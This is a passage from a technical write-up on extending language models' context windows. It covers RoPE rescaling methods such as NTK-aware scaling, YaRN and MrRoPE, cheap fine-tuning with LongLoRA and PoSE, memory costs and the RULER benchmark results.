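An agent may still be able to follow the general direction of a task from its record when positions are blurred, but it needs the exact order of the text to copy an argument into a tool call or edit one line of a file. Low perplexity on books is weak evidence of how well it will do that copying and editing.

### NTK-aware scaling

The first fix came from another pseudonymous developer, bloc97, in a Reddit post. The fix is named after the neural tangent kernel, a theory of how networks learn, which predicts that a network has trouble learning fine detail if its inputs contain no high frequencies. It therefore slows the fast pairs very little and the slow pairs a lot.

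The simplest way to do so is to change the base *b*. Pair 0 has *θ*₀ = 1 whatever the base is, so it stays as it was. The slowest pair should slow by the full factor *s*, as in interpolation, and that requirement fixes the new base *b*′:

$$b'^{\,(d-2)/d} = s \cdot b^{(d-2)/d} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad b' = b \cdot s^{d/(d-2)}$$

With 128 dimensions and *s* = 32, the base rises from 10,000 to about 338,000, and pair *j* slows by a factor of 32 to the power *j*/63.

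Changing the base did much better than interpolation on models with no further training, but it slows some of the middle pairs too little. Over Llama 2's window of 4,096 tokens, for example, pair 55 turns through 0.24 of a circle. To stay within that range on a text 32 times as long, the pair must slow by a factor of 32. The new base slows it by a factor of only 20.6, so it turns through 0.37 of a circle and reaches angles the model didn't see in training.

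Users therefore had to set *s* higher than the extension they wanted and find a good value by trial and error. Fine-tuning also worked less well with this method than with positional interpolation. Meta nevertheless used a version of the method in Code Llama, its family of coding models, and set the base to one million by hand.

### NTK-by-parts and its ramp

The next version, also from bloc97, decides separately for each pair. It counts how many full circles the pair makes in the original window:

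$$r_j = \frac{L}{2\pi\, b^{2j/d}}$$

A pair that has gone round many times has already been at every angle. Longer texts hold no new angles for it, so slowing it would sacrifice resolution and gain nothing. If a pair has never completed a circle, every distance in training had its own angle, and larger distances will produce new ones. That pair has to slow by the full factor *s*. The method handles the pairs in between with a ramp, which has a lower limit *α* and an upper limit *β*:

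$$\gamma(r) = \begin{cases} 0 & r < \alpha \\ \dfrac{r-\alpha}{\beta-\alpha} & \alpha \le r \le \beta \\ 1 & r > \beta \end{cases} \qquad\qquad \theta_j' = (1-\gamma)\,\frac{\theta_j}{s} + \gamma\,\theta_j$$

Peng and colleagues found by experiment that *α* = 1 and *β* = 32 suit the Llama family. Llama 2 has 128 dimensions per head, a base of 10,000 and *L* = 4,096, so

$$r_j = \frac{4{,}096}{2\pi \times 10{,}000^{\,j/64}} \approx 651.9 \times 10^{-j/16}$$

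The upper limit of 32 circles falls between pair 20, which makes 36.7, and pair 21, which makes 31.7. The lower limit falls between pair 45, which makes 1.004, and pair 46, which makes 0.87. Pairs 0 to 20 therefore stay unchanged, pairs 21 to 45 are partly interpolated, and pairs 46 to 63 are fully interpolated.

Pair 32, for example, is in the mixed range. It makes 6.52 circles, so *γ* = 5.52/31 ≈ 0.178. At *s* = 32, its new frequency is 0.822/32 + 0.178 ≈ 0.204 of the old one, so it slows by a factor of about 4.9. The table shows how much each method slows selected pairs when it extends Llama 2 from 4,096 to 131,072 tokens.

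| Pair | Circles in 4,096 tokens | Interpolation | NTK-aware | NTK-by-parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 652 | 32 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 36.7 | 32 | 3.0 | 1 |
| 32 | 6.5 | 32 | 5.8 | 4.9 |
| 40 | 2.1 | 32 | 9.0 | 15.5 |
| 46 | 0.87 | 32 | 12.6 | 32 |
| 55 | 0.24 | 32 | 20.6 | 32 |
| 63 | 0.08 | 32 | 32 | 32 |

### The attention temperature

YaRN adds one more change to NTK-by-parts. A longer window holds more tokens, and each receives a little of the attention. Suppose one relevant token scores 8 points higher than the others, which all have the same score. It gets 42 per cent of the attention weight among 4,096 tokens, but 2 per cent among 131,072.

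YaRN counters this by dividing all the scores by a temperature *t*, which is below 1 for any extended window and so makes the differences between scores larger. The recommended value for LLaMA and Llama 2 comes from

$$\sqrt{1/t} = 0.1 \ln s + 1$$

At *s* = 32 the factor is about 1.35. The software multiplies both the rotated query and the rotated key by it, so their product grows by a factor of 1.35², or about 1.81. In the example, the lead of 8 points becomes 14.5 and the relevant token gets 94 per cent of the weight. Since the factor can go into the stored table of rotations, the attention code doesn't change and the model runs no slower.

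Peng and colleagues found the formula by trying different temperatures on all four sizes of LLaMA, without fine-tuning, and fitting a curve to the temperatures that gave the lowest perplexity. In a check on 896 documents of 16,000 tokens each, the best temperature was about the same across documents and across positions in the window.

*Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) later gave a theoretical case for this kind of correction, using a very simplified model of attention. In that model, if the multiplier on attention scores grows too slowly with the number of tokens *n*, attention spreads almost evenly and the tokens become hard to tell apart. If it grows too fast, each token attends only to itself. The boundary between these outcomes is a multiplier that grows like log *n*.

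YaRN's multiplier eventually grows like the square of log *s*, because the factor applies to both the query and the key, as *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (2026) explains. The difference from logarithmic growth hardly matters at the lengths people used. At *s* = 32, the multiplier of 1.81 is the sum of 1, 0.69 from the log *s* term, and 0.12 from the (log *s*)² term.

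### How well YaRN worked

Peng and colleagues compared the four methods on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, which they extended from 2,048 to 32,768 tokens. They tested each method both without further training and after 400 training steps on books. They measured perplexity on ten long documents from a mathematical collection, on which the original model scored 4.05 at 2,048 tokens.

| Method | Perplexity at 32,768, no training | After 400 steps |
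|---|---|---|
| Interpolation | over 100 | 3.57 |
| NTK-aware | over 10 | 8.49 |
| NTK-by-parts | over 10 | 2.81 |
| YaRN | 3.45 | 2.77 |

The temperature makes a huge difference without training but almost none after 400 training steps, so the model evidently learns most of what the temperature supplies during those steps. YaRN without training also slightly outperformed interpolation with training.

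The main experiment extended the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. For a window of 65,536 tokens (*s* = 16), Peng and colleagues trained for 400 steps, using 64 texts of about 64,000 tokens per step. For 131,072 tokens (*s* = 32), they took the finished *s* = 16 model, changed the scale factor and trained for 200 more steps. They reused the same 64,000-token texts because they lacked the computing power for longer ones. Both rounds of training together took 384 GPU-hours for the 7-billion-parameter model.

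| Model | 8,192 tokens | 32,768 | 65,536 | 131,072 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, *s* = 16 | 3.51 | 2.65 | 2.42 | over 10 |
| 7B, *s* = 32 | 3.56 | 2.70 | 2.45 | 2.37 |
| 13B, *s* = 16 | 3.25 | 2.50 | 2.29 | over 10 |
| 13B, *s* = 32 | 3.29 | 2.53 | 2.31 | 2.24 |

The *s* = 16 models fail at 131,072 tokens for the same reason that the original LLaMA failed at 4,096. For the slow pairs, dividing by 16 turns position 131,072 into 8,192, twice the longest position in Llama 2's original training. Dividing by 32 turns it into 4,096, the end of the range covered in that training. This is probably also why the *s* = 32 models could work on texts twice as long as any in their fine-tuning. The slow pairs had already covered those angles in the original training.

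Performance therefore drops as abruptly past the end of the new window as it did past the end of the old one. Extending the window further also has a small drawback, since the *s* = 32 models perform slightly worse than the *s* = 16 models at every length both can handle.

Ten documents is a small sample. Perplexity also averages over all tokens, and a model can predict many of them from the last few words. Peng and colleagues themselves doubted that perplexity shows whether a model can attend to its entire window. For example, the 13-billion-parameter Code Llama's perplexity rose beyond 100,000 tokens, but the model could still find a hidden number at 128,000.

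Dynamic scaling, a variant, suits texts that keep growing, such as an agent's record. It recomputes *s* as the text grows, with *s* = max(1, *l*/*L*) for a text of *l* tokens, so behavior is unchanged until the text exceeds the model's original window. A fixed *s* distorts positions even when the text is short. On LLaMA with YaRN and no further training, perplexity at 2,048 tokens was 4.05 with dynamic scaling and 4.61 with *s* fixed at 16, and the two matched at 32,768. Serving software usually stores keys after rotating them, but those keys become wrong as soon as *s* changes, so dynamic scaling requires storing them unrotated.

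### What training-free successors add

The version without training matters most to the question of whether short context windows hold back AI agents, because it only requires editing a few numbers in the software that runs the model. In January 2026, Tian and colleagues proposed MrRoPE to improve this version. They compare RoPE to a way of writing numbers. On a car's odometer, the last digit turns quickly and the first one slowly, much like RoPE's fast and slow pairs. An odometer with a fixed number of digits can count further if each digit runs through more values before carrying over to the next.

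In this view, NTK-aware scaling enlarges all the digits by the same factor. YaRN enlarges only the middle digits and leaves the fast and slow ends alone. With the usual *α* and *β*, the faster digits in the middle get the largest increases when the scale factor is below 32, and the increases are equal at exactly 32. Plain interpolation shrinks the number instead and leaves the digits as they are.

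Tian and colleagues suspected that YaRN slows the faster middle pairs too much. They kept its limits and temperature but tried two other patterns for the middle pairs. MrRoPE-Uni uses equal increases in the slowdown, and MrRoPE-Pro uses increases that start small and grow. For Llama 2 at *s* = 16, YaRN slows pair 32 by a factor of 4.4, MrRoPE-Uni by 3.6 and MrRoPE-Pro by 1.9. All three reach the full factor of 16 by pair 46.

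MrRoPE-Pro did best in tests by Tian and colleagues, who used it to extend Llama 3 8B, a later Meta model, from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens with no training. Perplexity at the full length was 2.34, against 2.38 for YaRN. The gap was wider on RULER, a set of synthetic long-text tasks, where MrRoPE-Pro scored 86.6 and YaRN 79.9. On a harder test, finding one value in a long list of keys and values, MrRoPE-Pro got 27 per cent right, YaRN 9 per cent and GPT-4 89 per cent. The gain was smaller on Qwen2.5-3B, which scored 53.2 on RULER at 128,000 tokens with MrRoPE-Pro and 50.1 with YaRN.

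Tian and colleagues also calculate a theoretical limit on Llama 2's window, which is 1,000 tokens for the unmodified model, 6,000 with YaRN and 28,000 with MrRoPE-Pro. The unmodified model's actual window is four times its calculated limit, so these figures are better for ranking the methods than for predicting how far each will extend the window. They did not test whether MrRoPE-Pro's advantage survives fine-tuning, and the history of YaRN's temperature gives some reason to expect that fine-tuning would shrink it.

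Other recent work suggests that methods that skip training are more limited. *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs* (2026) tested such methods only up to four times the training length, because their performance generally degrades beyond that. In *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning*, Mehta, Yin and Durrett (2026) found that applying YaRN without training raised two models' scores on a long-text reasoning test by a point or less, while fine-tuning on 4,000 short examples of the task raised them by more than 60 points.

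AdaRoPE is a compromise between the two approaches. It starts from YaRN's settings, freezes the model's weights and trains only each attention head's frequencies and temperature, typically 10,000 to 50,000 numbers in all. Wang and colleagues report that it extends an 8-billion-parameter Llama model better than YaRN does.

There may be a limit to what any choice of frequencies can achieve. Wu, Du and Peng (2026) show in *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* that fast pairs help a head tell neighbouring positions apart but can reverse its preference between two tokens as the distance changes. Under their assumptions, there is a length beyond which a given preference can't be both stable and sensitive to position. They still found room for improvement within that limit. Adjusting the strength of the fast pairs, without training, raised accuracy by up to 25 percentage points on Llama 3.1 8B, though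 that was the best result among 49 task settings. Retrieval and reasoning tasks tended to have opposite weaknesses, so the right adjustment depends on the task.

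## Training experiments on cost: LongLoRA and the price of a longer window

Extending a window without training takes almost no compute, but the models that handled long texts best had some extra training. The cost of that training determines who can extend a short window this way. In 2023 it seemed to require the resources of a large laboratory. The positional interpolation team used 32 A100s, a standard data-centre GPU at the time, to extend LLaMA's window to 8,192 tokens, and 128 for longer windows. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2023) considered this unaffordable for most researchers, and in *LongLoRA* they set out to do the training on one machine with eight A100s.

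### Why long texts are expensive to train on

Doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work of attention but only doubles the rest, because the other parts of a model process each token separately. Chen, Qian and colleagues counted the operations that Llama 2 7B performs to read a single text, in trillions:

| Text length (tokens) | Attention | Everything else | Attention's share |
|---|---|---|---|
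| 8,192 | 35 | 108 | 24.5% |
| 16,384 | 141 | 217 | 39.4% |
| 32,768 | 563 | 433 | 56.5% |
| 65,536 | 2,252 | 866 | 72.2% |

Reading 65,536 tokens as one text therefore takes 2.7 times as much computing as reading them as eight separate texts.

Training on longer texts also takes more memory. To work out how each weight should change, training software needs activations, the intermediate results from every layer for every token, and their number grows in proportion to the length of the text. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Out of the Memory Barrier*, argue that for long texts this memory is a tighter constraint than training time.

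These costs give developers a reason to do most of their training on short texts. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) reports that training a small model with 259 million parameters on 10 billion tokens took 27.9 GPU-hours with a 512-token window and 83.4 with a 32,000-token one. A developer who lengthens the window only at the end needs the extra GPU time for just a small part of the training.

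### Shifted sparse attention

The first part of LongLoRA reduces the computation that attention requires during training. It splits a text of 8,192 tokens, for example, into four groups of 2,048, and each token attends only to tokens in its own group. This cuts the attention computation to a quarter, but no information can pass between groups.

LongLoRA therefore shifts the groups by 1,024 tokens in half of the attention heads. In those heads, the first group runs from token 1,025 to token 3,072, across the boundary at 2,048. Information can cross a boundary in the shifted heads and then spread within a group in the others, so over many layers it can travel through the whole text. The last 1,024 tokens share a group with the first 1,024. That could leak later text to earlier tokens, but variants that kept the two sets apart did equally well.

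Chen, Qian and colleagues trained all the weights of Llama 2 7B for a 32,768-token window. Perplexity on books was 8.04 with full attention, 9.47 with attention limited to unshifted groups of tokens, and 8.08 with shifted groups. The model trained with shifted groups uses ordinary attention after training, so its users need no special software.

Restoring full attention for the test also repairs some of the damage from the groups. In a second comparison, which used a form of LoRA, it lowered perplexity from 9.17 to 8.39 without the shift, and from 8.64 to 8.12 with it. Some other ways of limiting attention did much worse. One that skipped through the text at regular intervals gave a perplexity of 24.03 even with full attention restored. Chen, Qian and colleagues think their groups work because they resemble the short texts used in the original training.

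### Widening LoRA

The second part of LongLoRA reduces memory by training fewer weights. Ordinary LoRA, applied to the attention layers, worked poorly for lengthening a window, and making its added matrices larger didn't help. Results improved when the embeddings and normalization layers were trained as well. The embeddings are the table that turns each token into a list of numbers, and the normalization layers rescale those numbers between steps to keep them in a stable range. The embeddings hold less than 2 per cent of Llama 2 7B's weights and the normalization layers about 0.004 per cent.

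| What the training adjusts | Perplexity at 32,768 tokens |
|---|---|
| All weights | 8.08 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 11.44 |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 11.98 |
| LoRA, rank 8, and normalization | 10.49 |
| LoRA, rank 8, and embeddings | 8.29 |
| LoRA, rank 8, and both | 8.12 |

All six runs used shifted sparse attention. Full attention with full fine-tuning reached a perplexity of 8.04, and replacing them with sparse attention and LongLoRA's version of LoRA raised it by 0.08. Nearly all of the improvement over ordinary LoRA came from training the embeddings. Chen, Qian and colleagues found this by experiment and don't explain it.

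### How far one machine gets

Chen, Qian and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B for 1,000 steps, with 64 texts per step, on the eight-GPU machine. The table compares the running time and the memory used on each GPU.

| Window | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | LongLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 7.4 h, 46.3 GB | 6.0 h, 25.7 GB | 5.2 h, 25.6 GB |
| 32,768 | 39.8 h, 68.8 GB | 36.5 h, 46.5 GB | 24.6 h, 46.4 GB |
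| 65,536 | out of memory | 92.5 h, 71.1 GB | 52.4 h, 69.8 GB |

LoRA accounts for almost all of the memory saving and sparse attention for most of the time saving. With software that also divides the weights among the GPUs, the same machine could extend the context window of the 7-billion-parameter model to 100,000 tokens, the 13-billion model to 65,536 and the 70-billion model to 32,768.

The 100,000-token model kept improving as it received more text, with its perplexity on books falling from 7.16 at 32,768 tokens to 7.04 at 100,000. But it did worse on short texts than a LongLoRA model extended only to 8,192 tokens, with a perplexity of 8.38 against 7.70 at 2,048 tokens. Chen, Qian and colleagues blame positional interpolation, which they used to rescale the positions.

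Smaller extensions are possible on smaller machines. *LongQLoRA* (2023) combined LongLoRA's attention with weights stored in 4 bits each, and doubled Llama 2 7B's window to 8,192 tokens on one 32 GB V100, an older GPU. *Long-Context Fine-Tuning with Limited VRAM* (Fedosov, Sazhin and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a 16 GB workstation card. Ordinary training already failed at 4,096 tokens on that card, but the paper's method reached 16,384 by keeping only the current segment of text on the card and moving the keys and values of earlier segments to main memory or disk.

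Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on texts of 4 million tokens with a single H200, a more recent data-centre GPU. Their software processes the text in chunks, discards each chunk's activations and recomputes them when needed. They mention a recent project that used 256 GPUs to reach the same length.

Training on long texts can fit on one GPU and still be slow. *MegaTrain* (2026) trained on texts of about 524,000 tokens using one GH200, but each step took 871 seconds, so a thousand steps would take about ten days.

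### Training on short texts with skipped positions

Training only on short texts can also save compute. In *PoSE*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained LLaMA on inputs of 2,048 tokens but changed the position numbers to imitate longer inputs. PoSE cuts each input in two at a random point and adds a random skip to the positions of the second piece. For example, the first 1,000 tokens might keep positions 0 to 999 while the other 1,048 get positions 5,000 to 6,047. The model then trains on distances of 4,001 to 6,047 between tokens in different pieces, although the input is short. The cut and the skip change with every input, so over many inputs the training covers every distance in the target window.

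PoSE needs the same amount of training however long the target window is. Zhu and colleagues used eight V100s for 1,000 steps of 64 inputs each, or 131 million tokens in all. With a target of 16,384 tokens, PoSE reached a perplexity of 4.60 on government reports, against 4.59 for training on full-length texts. On mathematical papers the figures were 2.60 and 2.53. Keeping each piece of text intact is important. An older method that left random gaps between individual tokens had a perplexity of 15.16 on the government reports.

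PoSE's longest extension, which used YaRN to take LLaMA to 128,000 tokens, was less impressive. The model didn't collapse, but its perplexity on books rose from 9.32 at 32,000 tokens to 11.33 at 128,000, meaning it predicted text less well with the longer context.

*EndPrompt* (2026) is a later variant that keeps the short text whole and adds a brief closing prompt, with its positions numbered as if it sat at the end of the target window. Llama models extended this way from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens averaged 76.0 on the synthetic RULER tasks, compared with 73.0 for LongLoRA and 69.2 for training on full-length texts.

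Training on short inputs is unlikely to improve a model's handling of long texts more than training on long texts does, so the full-length baseline may have been weak. The paper's results on LongBench, a collection of more realistic tasks, also look unreliable. The scores of the three rival methods differ by exactly one point in all six categories, yet the method that scores highest of the three in every category has the lowest average.

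### What the training costs

Peng and colleagues compared YaRN's training time with that of earlier projects, all on models with 7 billion parameters. The last column assumes an illustrative rental price of $2 per A100-hour.

| Project | Window (tokens) | A100-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| YaRN, LLaMA | 32,000 | 128 | $256 |
| YaRN, Llama 2 | 64,000 | 256 | $512 |
| YaRN, Llama 2 | 128,000 | 384 | $768 |
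| Positional interpolation, LLaMA | 16,000 | 640 | $1,280 |
| Code Llama | about 100,000 | 6,400 | $12,800 |
| Xiong and colleagues (Meta), Llama 2 | about 50,000 | 64,000 | $128,000 |

At twice that rental price, the 128,000-token window would still cost only $1,536. Meta reported 184,320 A100-hours for pretraining Llama 2 7B, which is 480 times as much as the 384 hours for the extension. The amount of text is similarly small. Multiplying steps, texts per step and tokens per text for YaRN's first round gives

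$$400 \times 64 \times 65{,}536 \approx 1.68 \text{ billion tokens}$$

The second round brings the total to about 2.5 billion, compared with the 2 trillion tokens that Meta used to pretrain Llama 2.

LongLoRA's timings suggest that the GPU-hours Peng and colleagues report for YaRN are plausible. With a 65,536-token window, LoRA with full attention used 740 GPU-hours for 4.2 billion tokens, or 176 per billion, compared with 153 per billion in YaRN's first round. LongLoRA used only 100 per billion. If it works equally well with YaRN's formula, it would cut the first round from 256 GPU-hours to about 168.

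The other rows reflect more than the efficiency of the formulas. Positional interpolation ran for more steps than YaRN, and software improved between the two experiments. When Chen, Qian and colleagues fully fine-tuned Llama 2 7B for a 16,384-token window, 64,000 texts took 130 GPU-hours. At that rate, twice as many texts, the most that the positional interpolation team used, would have taken 261 hours rather than 640. Xiong and colleagues continued pretraining on far more text, so their total includes much more than adjusting the model to new positions.

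Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2024) ran an even cheaper experiment in *Extending Llama-3's Context Ten-Fold Overnight*. They extended the context window of the chat version of Llama 3 8B from 8,000 to 80,000 tokens in eight hours on eight A800s, close relatives of the A100. At $2 per GPU-hour, the 64 GPU-hours would cost $128. They raised RoPE's base, trained with LoRA on 4-bit weights and, like LongLoRA, also trained the embeddings. Their 20,000 training examples included 3,500 for which GPT-4 wrote questions and answers about long texts. The model found a hidden sentence every time at lengths up to 80,000 tokens, and its average score on LongBench rose from 43.2 to 47.2.

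Developers who want a dependable long window can train on much more text. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes an extension dataset of about 117 billion tokens, 46 times the text that YaRN used. Arcee also found that training on texts longer than the target length helps. Its small model, Trinity Nano, scored 0.38 on a test of finding hidden items at 128,000 tokens after training at that length, and 0.55 after training at 256,000. The recipes that use less compute skip this step, and PoSE trains on texts shorter than the target.

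Extending the window can also make a model worse at short tasks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama 2 7B fell from 43.8 to 41.7 after YaRN extended it to 128,000 tokens, and Llama 2 13B fell from 55.8 to 51.9. Zhang and colleagues' model lost about 1.5 points. These losses are small compared with what an agent gains from a window ten or thirty times as long, provided it can use the window.

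These costs don't include failed runs or the engineers' time, which could easily exceed a few hundred dollars. But only one person has to pay them, because whoever extends an open-weight model's context window can publish the new weights for everyone else to download.

### The memory a long window takes in use

Each user still has to pay for running the longer window. When a model writes a new token, it needs the keys and values of all the earlier ones, and serving software stores them to avoid computing them again. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers, each with 32 heads, and each head stores a key and a value of 128 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, that comes to

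$$2 \times 32 \times 32 \times 128 \times 2 = 524{,}288 \text{ bytes} = 0.5 \text{ MiB per token}$$

This store takes 2 GiB for the original window of 4,096 tokens and 64 GiB for a full window of 131,072. The weights take about 13 GB more, so one agent with a full window needs roughly all of an 80 GB data-centre GPU. A 24 GB gaming card would run out of memory at around 20,000 tokens, which is a bigger obstacle for a hobbyist than the training.

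Newer models need far less memory for the same window. In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one set of keys and values. Some models also use local layers, which attend only to recent tokens. gpt-oss, for example, alternates them with full-attention layers. The table applies both techniques to a model with Llama 2 7B's dimensions. The local layers in the last two rows keep only the latest 4,096 tokens, a size chosen for illustration.

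| Design | Store for 131,072 tokens |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B as released | 64 GiB |
| Four query heads share each key and value | 16 GiB |
| The same, with half the layers local | 8.3 GiB |
| The same, with three quarters of the layers local | 4.4 GiB |

Storing each number in one byte instead of two would halve any of these figures. Larger models need more memory. Li and colleagues give a figure of 64 GB for 256,000 tokens in a model with four-way sharing, twice what the second row implies for that length.

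The owner of an older model can't add shared heads or local layers by changing a setting, because the weights have to suit them. Moving the store to the computer's main memory doesn't require changing the weights. Li and colleagues did this during training and kept the slowdown under 5 per cent by fetching each layer's data in advance. An agent would probably slow down more, because writing text one token at a time leaves less computation to run during the transfers.

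### Would another architecture raise the price?

Extending the context window of a model that uses RoPE takes little compute because one formula controls how the model marks positions. Some models have no position formula and get word order from the fact that each token can attend only to earlier ones. These models might be harder to extend.

Wang, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding*, trained a model without position encoding, with 1.1 billion parameters, on texts of 2,048 tokens. It worked on texts about 20 per cent longer, compared with 10 per cent for a similar model with RoPE, but it too failed once its attention began to spread evenly over too many tokens.

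That suggested a remedy much like YaRN's temperature. Multiplying every attention score by 1.2, with no training, lowered the model's perplexity on books at 4,096 tokens from 327 to 16.0, close to its 14.6 at 2,048. One multiplier wasn't enough for longer texts, so Wang, Ji and colleagues tuned a separate one for each of the model's 704 heads, using 30 million tokens. Perplexity at 8,192 tokens was then 18.8, but at 2,048 tokens it rose to 18.3. The RoPE model did better without any training, reaching 15.0 at 8,192 tokens with YaRN.

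*Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes another way to extend the context window. The researchers averaged a model's internal vectors at each position over many texts, which cancels out the content and leaves the part that depends on position. They then stretched these averages over a longer text and inserted them at the fourth layer. This gave a perplexity of 15.6 at 4,096 tokens, compared with 11.9 at 2,048 for the unmodified model. At 8,192 tokens, perplexity was 73.8, which is too high to be useful.

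Leaving out position encodings therefore makes a window somewhat harder to extend, at least without retraining. Both groups used small models they had trained themselves and left the main weights frozen. Someone determined to lengthen the window would also fine-tune the weights on long texts, and these experiments don't show how well that would work.

Commercial model designs are making context windows easier to extend. Arcee's models mix local and full attention layers, and Arcee extended only the full attention layers, leaving the local layers' windows unchanged. It describes the process as "extremely smooth". Developers have good commercial reasons to choose such designs, because they also reduce the compute needed to process long texts. A model built to resist extension would probably lose some of that efficiency.

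## Benchmark tests of whether a lengthened window is usable

A few hundred dollars of training can stop a model from breaking down on long texts. But an agent also has to find an old tool result among many similar ones, copy it exactly and combine it with others. On benchmarks that test these abilities, models with lengthened windows often do well only on texts much shorter than their stated limits.

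### Why low perplexity and a found passkey prove little

In *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025) cropped long texts to the length of the model's original window, so the model never received the earlier text. Perplexity still held steady on texts up to twice that length, as it did for a model extended with YaRN. A model can therefore have good perplexity on a long text while ignoring the earlier part of it.

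*Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs* reports that speeding up RoPE's slow pairs, so that each completes a full circle during training, improves perplexity on long texts. But a 1-billion-parameter model built this way scored 16.0 on the RULER tasks at 4,000 tokens and only 2.4 at 16,000.

A model must use distant text to find a passkey, but the search is unusually easy. The number stands out from the filler, and the question repeats the words beside it, so the model only has to match words. Hsieh, Sun and colleagues (2024) found in *RULER* that models with nearly perfect scores on this kind of test got much worse at other tasks as the text got longer.

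### RULER and effective context

RULER has 13 tasks in four groups, with computer-generated inputs of any chosen length:

- **Retrieval:** find one planted item among look-alikes, or find several items at once.
- **Tracing:** follow scattered statements such as X1 = 12345, X2 = X1 and X3 = X2, then list every variable equal to 12345.
- **Aggregation:** pick out the most frequent words in a long list.
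- **Question answering:** answer from one relevant document among many irrelevant ones.

Hsieh and colleagues tested models on 500 examples of each task at each of six lengths. They defined a model's effective context as the longest tested length at which its average score exceeds 85.6 per cent, Llama 2 7B's score at 4,000 tokens. All 17 models had stated windows of at least 32,000 tokens, but only about half exceeded that score at 32,000 tokens.

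| Model | Stated window | Effective context | Score at 4,000 | At 32,000 | At 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1 million | over 128,000 | 96.7 | 95.9 | 94.4 |
| GPT-4 | 128,000 | 64,000 | 96.6 | 93.2 | 81.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 128,000 | 64,000 | 96.5 | 94.8 | 66.6 |
| Qwen2 72B | 128,000 | 32,000 | 96.9 | 94.1 | 53.7 |
| Llama 3 70B, extended by GradientAI | 1 million | 16,000 | 95.1 | 85.4 | 72.1 |
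| Together 7B | 32,000 | 4,000 | 88.2 | 63.0 | 0.0 |
| LongChat 7B | 32,000 | under 4,000 | 84.7 | 59.3 | 0.0 |
| LongAlpaca 13B | 32,000 | under 4,000 | 60.6 | 43.6 | 0.0 |

The last three models are the closest to the cheap extensions described earlier, and LongAlpaca comes from the LongLoRA team. Their effective contexts make them look useless on long texts, but this is partly because of the threshold. LongChat misses it by less than a point at 4,000 tokens, and LongAlpaca is weak even on short texts. At 32,000 tokens, all three lose a serious amount of quality but still keep about 70 per cent of their short-text score.

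Training on longer texts doesn't guarantee a longer effective context. GradientAI's model was trained with a million-token window but passes only up to 16,000 tokens. Qwen2 72B was trained on sequences of 32,000 tokens and relies on position adjustments beyond that, yet it outscores GradientAI's model at 32,000. Model size also matters. Among three Yi models with the same training data and the same 200,000-token window, the 34-billion-parameter model's score fell much less as inputs grew longer than the 6-billion-parameter model's did.

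Yi-34B's mistakes would matter in an agent, whose record is full of identifiers and similar-looking results. The model sometimes returned only part of a 32-digit identifier. When look-alike items filled the whole text, its score fell by about 40 points at 256,000 tokens, and it often returned a value located near the correct one. On a word-counting task at 128,000 tokens, more than 80 per cent of its outputs copied the worked example in the prompt.

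Tang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Position Bias Correction Is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting*, tested the YaRN version of Llama 2 7B with the 64,000-token window. For each question, they gave the model about 28,000 tokens of documents, with the answer in only one document. It answered 35.8 per cent of the questions correctly. When they repeatedly moved the documents that received the most attention to the end, accuracy rose to 70.7 per cent. The model could therefore use much of the information it had missed, but only when it was near the end.

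A different Llama 2 model with a 32,000-token window scored 72.8 per cent without reordering. Unlike the YaRN model, it had been trained to follow instructions, so the gap between their scores can't be attributed to YaRN alone. An automated research system ran the experiments and wrote most of the paper, with human review. Reordering is also less suited to agents, because an agent's record makes sense only in order.

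### Does untrained YaRN just crop the text?

Gelberg and colleagues found that a model using YaRN without further training fails to find information outside the cropped text, even though its perplexity looks fine. Their results for SmolLM, a model with 362 million parameters and a 2,048-token window, closely fit this finding. They hid an item at every depth of a longer text and averaged the success rates, so a model that could use only the last 2,048 tokens would find the item half the time in a text twice as long as its window, and a quarter of the time in one four times as long. The last column shows their method, DroPE.

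| Text length | Expected from cropping | YaRN, no training | DroPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × window | 50% | 48.3% | 74.9% |
| 4 × window | 25% | 25.6% | 55.0% |
| 8 × window | 12.5% | 12.2% | 52.2% |

They blame the compression of RoPE's slow pairs, its low frequencies. Heads that look for a fixed distance, such as the previous token, mostly use the fast pairs, which YaRN barely changes. Heads that look for related content mostly use the slow pairs, which YaRN slows by the full scale factor *s*. At distance *δ*, that changes the angle of a slow pair by

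$$\delta\theta_j - \frac{\delta\theta_j}{s} = \left(1 - \frac{1}{s}\right)\delta\theta_j$$

The change grows with distance. Suppose a pair turns 6 degrees over 100 tokens and 90 degrees over 1,500. At *s* = 2 both angles halve, so nearby matches shift by 3 degrees and distant ones by 45. In a small Qwen model, Gelberg and colleagues found that YaRN moved a content head's attention among the tokens around the hidden item but hardly changed a head that tracks position.

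They argue that any method that only rescales RoPE will inevitably have this problem, because slowing the rotation to avoid new angles also shifts distant matches.

The compression may be inevitable, but the amount of damage varies between models. *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs* tested untrained YaRN on a 3-billion-parameter model with a 4,000-token training length. Its RULER score was 43.9 at 4,000 tokens, 45.1 at 8,000 and 40.1 at 16,000. Cropping would have removed three quarters of each 16,000-token text, which should have lowered the score by far more than four points. The models in the two papers differ in size, training length and frequencies, and neither paper tests which difference matters.

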